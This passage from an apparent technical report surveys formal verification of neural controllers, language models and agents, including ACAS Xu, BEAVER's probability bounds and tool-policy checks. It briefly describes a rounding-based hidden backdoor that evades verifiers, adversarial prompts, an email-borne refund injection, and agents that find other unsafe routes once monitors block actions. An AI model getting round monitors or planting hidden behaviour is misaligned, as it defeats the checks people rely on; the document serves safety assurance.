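Proof certificates provide stronger evidence. The verifier records the steps of its proof, and a much smaller program, the checker, confirms them. Take the earlier network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x from −1 to 1 and the property that y is at most 0.6. Call the two ReLU outputs a and b. A certificate could state that the proof splits the region at 0 and uses these facts:

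- for x from −1 to 0, a = 0 and b ≥ 0, so a − b ≤ 0
- for x from 0 to 1, a = x and b ≥ x − 0.5, so a − b ≤ 0.5

The checker only has to confirm that the two parts cover the region, that each inequality follows from the definition of a ReLU, and that the subtraction is right. It can do this with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. It doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the inequalities, so a bug in that search can't make it accept a false proof. An assessor who has to establish that the tools are trustworthy can then concentrate on the checker.

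The extra work depends on how many parts the proof needs, and branch and bound on a large network can produce a great many. A proof with a million parts and 10,000 numbers for each part would contain 10 billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. The verifier has to save all of this as it works, and the checker has to read it.

The 2026 competition didn't require certificates for claimed proofs, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. This requirement would stop tools from earning points for proofs that nobody has checked.

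Certificates would not stop the attack by Szász and colleagues, though. The hidden behaviour never occurs in exact arithmetic, so a checker that uses exact arithmetic would correctly accept the proof. Detecting the attack would require a certificate that describes the rounding and every order of addition that the deployed machine might use.

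## Case studies of learned controllers

Most proofs in the verification competition concern a single run of a network. A controller runs repeatedly in a closed loop, meaning that its output changes its surroundings, which determine its next input. A proof about one run therefore covers only one decision in the loop.

### Unrolling a controller with its environment

To check k steps, a verifier needs a model of the environment as well as the network. Let N be the network, and let E(s, a, s′) be true if the environment can move from state s to state s′ after action a. The formula for a bounded check is then

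I(s₀) ∧ a₀ = N(s₀) ∧ E(s₀, a₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ aₖ₋₁ = N(sₖ₋₁) ∧ E(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, sₖ)

together with the requirement that the property fails in at least one of the states. This is the usual formula for bounded model checking, with each step split into the network's action and the environment's response. E may allow several responses to the same action, because a person or another aircraft can move in different ways.

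The formula contains k copies of the network, so a network with 48 ReLUs has up to 2^48 cases in one step and up to 2^240 in five.

Over-approximation avoids this case analysis but can lose precision at every step. Suppose the warehouse robot is x metres from the centre of its lane, with x between −1 and 1, and its network steers it halfway back at each step. The command is u = −0.5x, so the new position is x + u = 0.5x, and after ten steps the robot is within a millimetre of the centre. Interval analysis ignores that u depends on x, so it puts u between −0.5 and 0.5 and the new position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range extends about 58 metres either side of the centre. If the property is that the robot stays within 2 metres of the centre, the proof fails at the second step.

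Methods that track how u depends on x get this example exactly right. With a real network they usually add some error too, and a wider range at one step leaves more ReLUs to approximate at the next.

Forward reachability analysis encloses all the states that a system can reach at each step. If no enclosure up to step k contains a bad state, developers can claim that the modelled system is safe for k steps, or T seconds. According to Ladner and colleagues, two of the verifiers in the 2026 competition, CORA and NNV, can also analyse closed loops. One application is checking that a car keeps a safe distance over a time horizon.

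### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft, called the ownship, how to turn to avoid another, called the intruder. The original design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore compressed the table into 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

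The system chooses a network according to the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes as input the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores each of five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary. The other four are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

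Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks in 2017.

| Situation and required output | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: a turn | 42 | 0 | 0 |
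| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: a turn | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": strong left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
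| 10. Distant intruder, another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are counts of networks, since some properties apply to many of the 45. Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five in a timeout. Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations of property 2 later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. That requirement was therefore too strict. The other counterexample, to property 8, revealed a fault in a network, whose output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy.

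The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours in total. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic and checked the rounding error, but it did not guarantee soundness. The networks are now a competition benchmark with 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds. The winning tool in 2026 left at most 18 instances undecided.

These properties test whether the advice is consistent and free of unnecessary turns. They don't establish that following it prevents collisions, a question Katz and colleagues left to future work. Property 3, for example, applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and the aircraft are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. Even if the ownship starts a strong turn immediately, it moves less than 30 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will have a near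 mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet of each other, even though the network gives the required advice.

### What happens over a whole encounter

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines whole encounters. Its model favours the system by assuming that both aircraft fly at constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, and counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

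They first changed the system slightly so that it rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each decision. The networks then have finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can run them on each one. Next, they worked backwards from the collision states, which they divided into 1,267,200 sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept only the grid cells in which the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision, and repeated the process.

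If the search from a set runs out of earlier states, no encounter of any length ends in that set, so the proof has no step limit. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a collision in the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replayed that collision on the original networks without rounding.

In their first attempt, Bak and Tran found collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute. In one, a slow ownship starts turning as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but can't get out of the way in time. In another, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. The angle to the intruder then jumps from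 −180 to 180 degrees, which is the same direction but the opposite end of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

They did prove safety for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the system with rounding. It also covers the aircraft's positions only at one-second intervals, and two aircraft closing head-on at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in half a second. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search again found a collision in the original system.

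Random testing under the same assumptions missed much of what the backward search found. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations, the number that an earlier evaluation had used. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch produced 17 collisions on average, none of them with an ownship faster than 452 feet per second. The backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. With the aircraft converging vertically, all 150 million simulations produced about seven collisions, so more than 90 of the 100 batches had none. These rates don't estimate the danger in real traffic, because the simulations sampled all speeds and angles uniformly.

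The networks were an early prototype, and even a system that causes some collisions may prevent many more. But the results show why proofs about single decisions don't establish that a whole encounter is safe. Each of the ten properties restricts the advice in one kind of situation, and none refers to where the aircraft will be after following it. Networks could therefore satisfy all ten and still steer the ownship into a collision. Proving more properties of this kind would not help unless the proof also connected each decision to the next through the aircraft's motion.

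### Extending a bounded check beyond its limit

Researchers have tested k-induction on learned controllers for computer networks. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, a tool for verifying controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Its predecessor, whiRL 1.0, combined bounded model checking with a neural network verifier. It was good at finding violations, but could prove useful properties only under very strong assumptions, such as that every run ends within a few steps.

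Both versions examined the same three controllers. Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet, Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next few seconds of a video, and DeepRM assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs.

| Controller and property | whiRL 1.0 | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora: never slows down in excellent conditions | Violated | Proved a limit on the size of the slowdown |
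| Aurora: eventually speeds up if conditions stay excellent | Undecided | Proved with k = 2 |
| Aurora: eventually slows down if conditions stay poor | Undecided | Proved with k = 5 |
| Pensieve: raises the resolution after good downloads | Violated | No new result |
| Pensieve: lowers the resolution after poor downloads | Undecided | Proved with k = 1, under assumptions |
| DeepRM: doesn't wait when everything is free and the jobs are small | Proved | Proved a more general property |
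| DeepRM: waits when nothing is free (small or large jobs) | Violated | Proved that it never prefers to wait |

For Aurora's second property, whiRL 2.0 searched for k consecutive decisions, starting from any state, that were all made in excellent conditions and never raised the sending rate. No such sequence exists for k = 2, so at least one of any two consecutive decisions in these conditions raises the rate. The proof took only seconds, and it bounds how long the increase can take as well as showing that it eventually happens. The equivalent proof for poor conditions needed five copies of the network and about 4.5 hours, although the network has just 48 ReLUs.

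These proofs need almost no model of the internet. Aurora's input describes the results of its last ten decisions, so consecutive inputs share nine of those results. The proofs assume only this overlap and that the measurements stay within the range that counts as excellent. If Aurora's own higher rate congests the network, conditions are no longer excellent and the proofs don't cover what follows.

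The Pensieve result is narrower than the table suggests. With k = 1 the sequence is a single state, so the proof covers only one decision. The formal definition also uses the same download time for all eight recent pieces of video, with values from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. The proof therefore does not cover a history in which one piece took 5 seconds and the next took 9.

Proving a property of DeepRM was more informative than searching for violations. whiRL 1.0 had found inputs for which the controller tried to schedule a job although no resources were free. Amir and colleagues proved that, whenever the queue contains identical jobs, the controller gives "schedule job 2" a higher probability than "wait", regardless of what resources are free. The counterexamples were therefore typical of its behaviour, and blocking only those inputs would have left the fault in place.

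Retraining can invalidate such results, and two controllers that score equally well in training may need different proofs. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards. Some versions failed to slow down in poor conditions when the measurements in the recent history differed by a factor of two or more. In other versions, the failures depended on the measurements' absolute size.

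### Certificates for unlimited time

A barrier certificate can prove safety for runs of any length without unrolling the system. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- No step leads from a state where B is at most 0 to one where it is above 0.

The states where B is at most 0 form an inductive invariant, so a system that starts among them never leaves. For the warehouse robot, B(x) = |x| − 1 works. Even interval analysis, which earlier failed at the second step, can prove this if it handles the two sides of the lane separately. For x from 0 to 1, the command lies between −0.5 and 0, so the new position lies between −0.5 and 1, which is inside the region. The other side is symmetrical. The errors don't accumulate, because the proof covers one step from every state in the region and the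 next step starts from the same region.

A Lyapunov function V supports a stronger claim. V is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target. A system that starts where V is below some value c therefore stays in that region and, under standard conditions, approaches the target. For the robot, V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step.

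Finding such a function is difficult for a complicated system, so researchers now train a neural network to serve as one and then use a verifier to check whether it meets the conditions. The 2026 competition had a benchmark for each type of certificate. In cersyve, the safety benchmark, the verifiers refuted half of the candidates. This shows that training alone isn't evidence that a certificate is valid. A controller whose certificate was refuted may still be safe, since another certificate might succeed.

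The other benchmark concerns the stability of a drone. Ladner and colleagues describe each property as covering a randomly chosen ring of states, in which V lies between two values. A proof for one ring applies only to that ring. To claim that the drone is stable throughout a region, its developers would need proofs for rings that together cover the whole region.

In an assurance case, a finite-time result supports the claim that a system is safe for T seconds from given starting states, which may be enough for a task that ends, such as a landing. For a robot that works all day, the case needs a certificate that the robot stays safe forever inside a region, together with evidence that it starts there. Neither claim covers a robot that someone pushes out of the region.

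### Dependence on the environment model

Both claims can fail if the environment behaves in ways the model excludes, but the effect of a small error differs. In the robot example, every step from inside the region ends within 0.5 metres of the centre, while the region extends to 1 metre. An unmodelled push of up to 0.5 metres at every step would therefore never take the robot outside. If the steps only just ended inside the region, the certificate would still be valid in the model, but a very small push could take the robot outside. An assessor should therefore ask for the margin between where steps can end and the edge of the region.

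Errors can build up from one step to the next, but only until the time limit. Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight. If it instead turns by 1 degree per second while flying at 800 feet per second, it is about 700 feet from its predicted path after ten seconds, which is more than the collision radius.

Favourable assumptions strengthen counterexamples but weaken proofs. A real intruder may well fly straight, so a collision that occurs with a straight-flying intruder and perfect sensors is a serious finding. A proof under the same assumptions does not cover an intruder that turns.

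Sometimes the environment model is itself a neural network. In the drone benchmark, a small network replaces the equations of flight so that the verifier has to handle only ReLUs. The proofs apply to the original equations only if the developers also bound the network's approximation error. In another competition benchmark, an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A generative network produces the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene. A proof then covers only the images that this network can generate, which may not include images with rain on the lens.

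Developers can instead build uncertainty into E by allowing more responses to each action. Bak and Tran describe an earlier method that can account for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay. It proved that a simpler system related to ACAS Xu was safe, but only when both aircraft flew at fixed speeds. The analysis took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran's own method covered the same two speeds in about a minute on a large server, but it relied on ideal assumptions and rounded inputs.

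## Experiments on language models and agents

A language model also runs in a loop, because its output becomes part of its next input. It takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass. The response ends when the software picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

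Any token can follow any other, so the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^165 possible responses of 32 tokens. A formula covering them all would need 32 copies of a network that may have billions of parameters. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters and ran only once per property.

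The property is also hard to write down. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, and that no program can decide in general whether code is secure. Their verifier, BEAVER, therefore defines the property with a checker, a program that accepts or rejects a finished response.

### How BEAVER works

BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues first posted in December 2025 and have since revised, runs the network without analysing its internal calculations. A forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a longer text. For a prompt p and tokens t₁ to tₙ,

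μ(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

BEAVER stores the texts it has examined in a tree, or token trie. The root is the empty response and each branch adds one token. The ends of the branches make up the frontier, which BEAVER sorts into satisfying, violating and unresolved texts. At first the root is the only text and all the probability is unresolved. BEAVER then repeats two steps:

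1. Choose the unresolved text with the highest probability.
2. If the text is unfinished, run one forward pass and replace the text with all its possible continuations. If it is finished, run the checker and count its probability as satisfying or violating.

Suppose a user asks for a command that lists the files in a folder, and the checker rejects any response containing `rm`, the command that deletes files. The table simplifies an example from the paper. The last column gives the lower and upper bounds on the probability that a response passes the checker.

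| Step | Text chosen | Probability | Result | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | Continues as `ls` 0.60, `rm` 0.20 or `cat` 0.20 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | `ls` | 0.60 | Ends 0.40, or continues as `ls -la` 0.20 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls`, finished | 0.40 | Satisfies | 0.40 to 1 |
| 4 | `ls -la` | 0.20 | Ends 0.15, or continues 0.05 | 0.40 to 1 |
| 5 | `rm` | 0.20 | Ends 0.15, or continues 0.05 | 0.40 to 1 |
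| 6 | `cat` | 0.20 | Two continuations of 0.10 each | 0.40 to 1 |
| 7 | `ls -la`, finished | 0.15 | Satisfies | 0.55 to 1 |
| 8 | `rm`, finished | 0.15 | Violates | 0.55 to 0.85 |

After step 8, satisfying responses have a total probability of 0.55, violating ones 0.15 and unresolved texts 0.30. The probability of a satisfying response is therefore between 0.55 and 0.85. At a threshold of 0.9, BEAVER certifies the prompt as risky because the upper bound is below the threshold. At 0.7 it cannot yet decide, and at 0.5 it certifies the prompt as safe.

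The bounds are valid whenever BEAVER stops. Expanding a text only divides its probability among its continuations, so the three totals always add up to 1. To save time, BEAVER drops improbable tokens, but it counts their probability as unresolved. Some checkers let BEAVER reject a text early. In the example, no continuation can remove `rm`, so BEAVER could reject that branch at step 5 without a forward pass, which would lower the upper bound to 0.80.

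Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expansion is faster. Because a text is never more probable than its beginning, a verifier that builds the tree one forward pass at a time must expand every unfinished text with a probability above some tolerance ε to resolve every text above ε. BEAVER expands only those unfinished texts. Fewer than 1/ε texts of each length can be that probable. With a tolerance of 0.001 and a limit of 32 tokens, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes, however large the vocabulary.

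### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the privacy task, the model receives a person's name and the checker looks for real email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. In the secure-code task, the model continues a C or C++ program and the checker looks for known insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, the model continues a sentence and a trained classifier scores the result. Responses were limited to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others.

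Each task had 300 prompts, each combining a request with instructions that press the model to comply. The results therefore show behaviour under attack rather than in ordinary use. The threshold was 0.9, so a prompt is "risky" if the model violates the property more than 10 per cent of the time. Each cell gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts.

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
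|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER left only 6 per cent of the privacy cases undecided, because an email address is short and the model usually has few likely candidates. In secure code, it left 46 per cent undecided and certified 14 per cent as safe. Model size made little difference to the number of forward passes. On toxicity, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 511 per prompt and the 4-billion-parameter model 560. Each secure-code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes.

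Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as the sampling verifier did, but on secure code it certified only 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two produced similar verdicts, although sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes.

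The figure of 7.6 doesn't mean that ordinary testing would have missed these prompts. Most evaluators estimate a rate from samples, which takes far fewer samples than adding up exact probabilities. On the toxicity prompts, at least 68 per cent of Gemma's responses were toxic on average. If five out of ten sampled responses are toxic, an evaluator can be confident that the rate is above 10 per cent, since a rate of 10 per cent or less would produce such a result less than 0.2 per cent of the time. BEAVER's bounds remove that small chance of error.

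The method most similar to BEAVER, from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), gives only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. It can therefore show that a prompt is risky but, unlike BEAVER, never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the method and ran it on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma with the same budget as BEAVER. It certified 20 prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 47.

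### What a BEAVER verdict depends on

A "safe" prompt in this experiment may still produce a violation almost one time in ten. Few developers would accept that rate for a serious harm. To show that violations occur less than once in 10,000 responses, BEAVER would have to leave less than 0.01 per cent of the probability unresolved, but the tokens it dropped to save time accounted for an average of 2.4 per cent of the probability in secure code and 1.8 per cent in toxicity. Proving that a prompt fails this stricter standard is much easier, because a single violating response with a probability above 0.01 per cent is enough.

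The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved text but not the total probability of all unresolved texts. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, a tolerance of 0.001 left an average of 25 per cent of the probability unresolved. A tolerance of 0.0001 reduced this to 15 per cent and cut the number of open prompts from 143 to 99, but took about five times as many forward passes. Of the 44 newly settled prompts, 40 were safe and four were risky, so many of the open prompts may be safe ones that BEAVER has not run long enough to certify.

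Longer responses make the problem worse. Suppose the most likely token at each position has probability 0.9. The probability of even the most likely response then falls below 0.001 after 66 tokens, so with that tolerance BEAVER could not resolve any longer response. A paragraph is often longer than 66 tokens.

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and verified only the answer that followed each chain. In the secure code task, one model's draft program in the chain passed the checker 164 times, but BEAVER certified the final answer as risky for 80 of those chains, so reading the chain would have given false reassurance. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line. BEAVER's bounds apply to the answer after one particular chain, and any claim about the model's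 other chains is statistical.

A verdict also depends on how the software picks tokens. The main experiment used the model's own probabilities, which correspond to a temperature of 1. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely, and greedy decoding always picks the most likely one. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, greedy decoding changed the verdict for 163 of the 300 prompts. All 144 open prompts became risky or safe, and 19 others switched between risky and safe. A proof for a model at one temperature therefore doesn't cover the same model deployed at another.

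Even repeated runs with the same settings gave different verdicts for three to six of 300 prompts, because the server returned slightly different probabilities each time. The logic of the bounds is exact, but the bounds, like the neural network proofs that ignore rounding, rely on numbers that the deployed system may not reproduce.

BEAVER verifies one prompt at a time, so a claim about many prompts needs a random sample. In the privacy task, Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts from a pool of 10,000. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the pool is risky for every model. By the same calculation, at least 43 per cent of the pool is safe for Qwen3-4B. But the pool combines 50 requests with variations on one set of instructions, so neither figure applies to other kinds of prompt that an attacker might write.

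### Proofs about the network's calculations

To prove something about a whole set of inputs at once, a verifier has to bound the transformer's internal calculations, as it does an image classifier's. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) say in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that this is difficult partly because the dot products in attention multiply numbers that all depend on the input.

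Many methods use zonotopes, which keep track of some of these dependencies. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines a zonotope as the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q

where c is the centre, each g is a fixed direction and each β can be anything from −1 to 1. The verifier represents the permitted inputs as a zonotope, encloses each layer's output in another zonotope, and checks that the last one contains no violation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier CORA in this way. Linear layers need no approximation. For other operations, the verifier uses a linear approximation and adds a range that covers the error.

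If β lies between −1 and 1, then x = 1 + β and y = 1 − β each range from 0 to 2. Interval analysis puts their product between 0 and 4, but the product is 1 − β², which is never above 1. A zonotope records that x and y share the same β, but it cannot store β². The verifier can replace β² with a new, independent term between 0 and 1. This gives the right range for the product but loses how the product depends on x, so the bounds will be too wide if a later layer combines the product with x. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose adjustable linear bounds for such products to make the proofs more precise.

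The language models in this work are much smaller than those BEAVER can handle. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, 12 transformer blocks and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method tries to certify that the model's preferred next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input text change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, it certified 40 per cent of 50 texts.

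The rate was 54 per cent with a smaller safety margin, but some certificates were wrong. Raising the margin from 1.5 to 2 times the estimated error removed every wrong certificate from the 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, BERT-tiny. These tests used only 150 different texts, so up to about 2 per cent of similar texts could still have a wrong certificate, at 95 per cent confidence. Because the margin was chosen from test results, the certificates are weaker evidence than proofs from a sound verifier.

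Each certificate also covers only one next token, so a 32-token response would need 32 certificates, each for a different text. A certificate covers a change of wording only if the numbers representing the new words are within 0.002 of those representing the original words.

Another approach is to prove claims about a small part of a transformer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the circuit that appears to carry out one task, then uses a solver to check claims about it over a finite set of inputs and candidate tokens. For example, the solver can check whether a particular connection is necessary for the task. This makes an explanation of the model's behaviour precise enough to refute, but the proof doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen set.

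### Checking an agent's plan or tool policy

An agent's actions are often easier to describe formally than its text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions, each paired with the state that precedes it. A typical property requires the agent to verify a user's identity before it opens the user's data. A fixed plan is simple to check because it has only one sequence of actions. But many agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so developers may need to check the policy that determines which tools the agent can use in each state.

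Suppose an office agent has three tools:

- It may read a customer record at any time. The new record is unapproved.
- After reading a record, it may ask a person for approval. The person approves everything the agent has read so far, and the software turns on an approval flag.
- It may send an email if it has read no records or if the approval flag is on.

The property is that the agent never sends an email while it holds an unapproved record. Three yes-or-no variables describe the state: whether the agent has read a record, whether it holds an unapproved one, and whether the approval flag is on. A bounded check of three actions finds no violation, but a check of four finds one: read, ask for approval, read another record, send. The flag from the first approval is still on when the agent reads the second record.

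The developers can fix this by turning the flag off whenever the agent reads a record. The flag is then never on while the agent holds an unapproved record. This is an inductive invariant, so the property holds for any number of actions.

The proof doesn't require any knowledge of the language model. It covers every order in which the model could call the tools, including orders it would never produce. The policy therefore has to forbid every dangerous sequence, however unlikely, and may block useful work as a result. The software around the model must also enforce the policy, because an instruction in the prompt would not rule out the forbidden actions.

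The proof depends on the tools behaving as described. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, tested an agent that screened a Vietnamese bank's customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a misconfigured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. In a model of the plan, the action "check the sanctions list" would still have counted as done.

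The formal description can also be wrong. Developers sometimes use a language model to translate written requirements into the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes each action by its conditions and effects. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning.

Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and concluded that no system yet gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. Monitoring during operation is the most mature way to enforce safety, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study, 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. The survey gives the lowest grade of certainty to seven of its nine main claims, each of which rests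 on only one or two studies, so the numbers could change considerably. But without proofs about whole tasks, a developer has little precedent to rely on for an agent that works for hours.

### Adding probabilities to the check

Sometimes a policy can't forbid every harmful action. An agent that is allowed to issue refunds can issue one to the wrong person, for example. The developers may then want to show that violations are unlikely. Tuan and Sanyal propose a probabilistic form of bounded model checking, which requires that

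P(a run of at most k steps satisfies the property) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. They suggest calculating this with tools such as PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour. The tool needs the probability of every transition from one state to the next. Tuan and Sanyal themselves note that model checking usually assumes well-defined transitions, which language-model agents lack.

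Small errors in these probabilities can reverse the verdict. Suppose the model assumes that the agent makes a wrong refund with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Over 20 steps, the probability of at least one wrong refund is

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2.0 per cent

and the agent passes if δ is 5 per cent. If the real probability is 0.005 per step, the result is 9.5 per cent and the agent should fail. A longer run has a similar effect. With the original probability of 0.001, the chance of a wrong refund over 200 steps is about 18 per cent.

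Developers would usually have to estimate the probabilities from tests. Even a thousand steps without a wrong refund are not enough here, because at 95 per cent confidence the rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, or a 5.8 per cent chance of a wrong refund over 20 steps. Tuan and Sanyal describe 1 − δ as a confidence level, but it is the probability that a run complies if the model is right, and it doesn't include the uncertainty in the estimates.

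The probabilities may not even be constant, because a language model responds to its whole context, while a finite model may put thousands of different conversations into one state. If an email tells the agent to refund its sender, a wrong refund may become far more likely than average. BEAVER could bound the probability of a short tool call after one exact context, but the next context would need a new calculation. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes replacing the language model with a finite automaton whose transitions have weights, and testing on samples how well the two match. A check of the automaton would be exact, but samples give only statistical evidence that the language model behaves the same way.

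Tuan and Sanyal's pilot study evaluates a different part of their framework, the automatic generation of test scenarios from descriptions of an industry's rules. The scenarios covered 48.3 per cent of 125 regulatory requirements on average. Such tests could not supply transition probabilities for situations they do not create.

For a δ of 5 per cent, the developers may not need a transition model. If they run the agent 59 times, independently, at full length and under realistic conditions, and see no violation, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a violation is below 5 per cent. A transition model would be more useful for violations too rare to appear in a practical number of runs, but it would then depend on small probabilities that are just as hard to measure.

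## Small bounds in ordinary software: past defects and current practice

Engineers have used bounded checks on ordinary programs for much longer than on agents. They seldom have a completeness threshold for these programs, so they choose a bound the solver can handle and rely on past experience that faults tend to show up in small cases. Assessors have to judge this practice wherever an AI system relies on or writes ordinary code.

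### The small scope hypothesis

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, called this expectation the small scope hypothesis. The hypothesis is that most faults have a small counterexample, so checking every case up to some small size will find most of them. Jackson's modelling tool, Alloy, depends on it. The user sets a scope, the maximum number of objects of each kind, and Alloy searches every arrangement within it.

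The hypothesis is plausible because a loop runs the same code on the third element of a list as on the three-hundredth. Reinhard and colleagues turned this intuition into a proof for a few simple array programs. Most programs have no such proof, so the evidence has to come from past faults.

In 2002, Andoni and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Java data structures, including some from the standard library. They made mutants, copies of a program with one small deliberate fault, such as a "<" changed to "≤", and ran each method on every input up to a given number of objects. Small scopes were enough to run all the code and expose almost all the mutants. But mutants may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. When researchers control for the size of the test suite in large C and Java programs with real faults, the share of mutants a suite catches is only weakly correlated with the real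 faults it catches.

A fault can also be small in the sense that few conditions have to coincide to trigger it. Two conditions could make one ventilator fail, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a delivery rate below 2.2 litres per minute. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) compared how many conditions it took to trigger faults in software from several fields. One or two conditions were enough for 97 per cent of the faults in medical devices, 93 per cent in a NASA database, 76 per cent in a web browser and 70 per cent in a web server. No fault needed more than six. The medical figure comes from 109 recall reports that were detailed enough to count the conditions.

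If no fault depends on more than two settings, testers don't have to try every combination. Three on/off settings have eight combinations, but the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover every pair of values for any two settings. These tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three settings are on. NIST, the US standards institute, therefore recommends covering every combination of values for any four to six settings, and calls this "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

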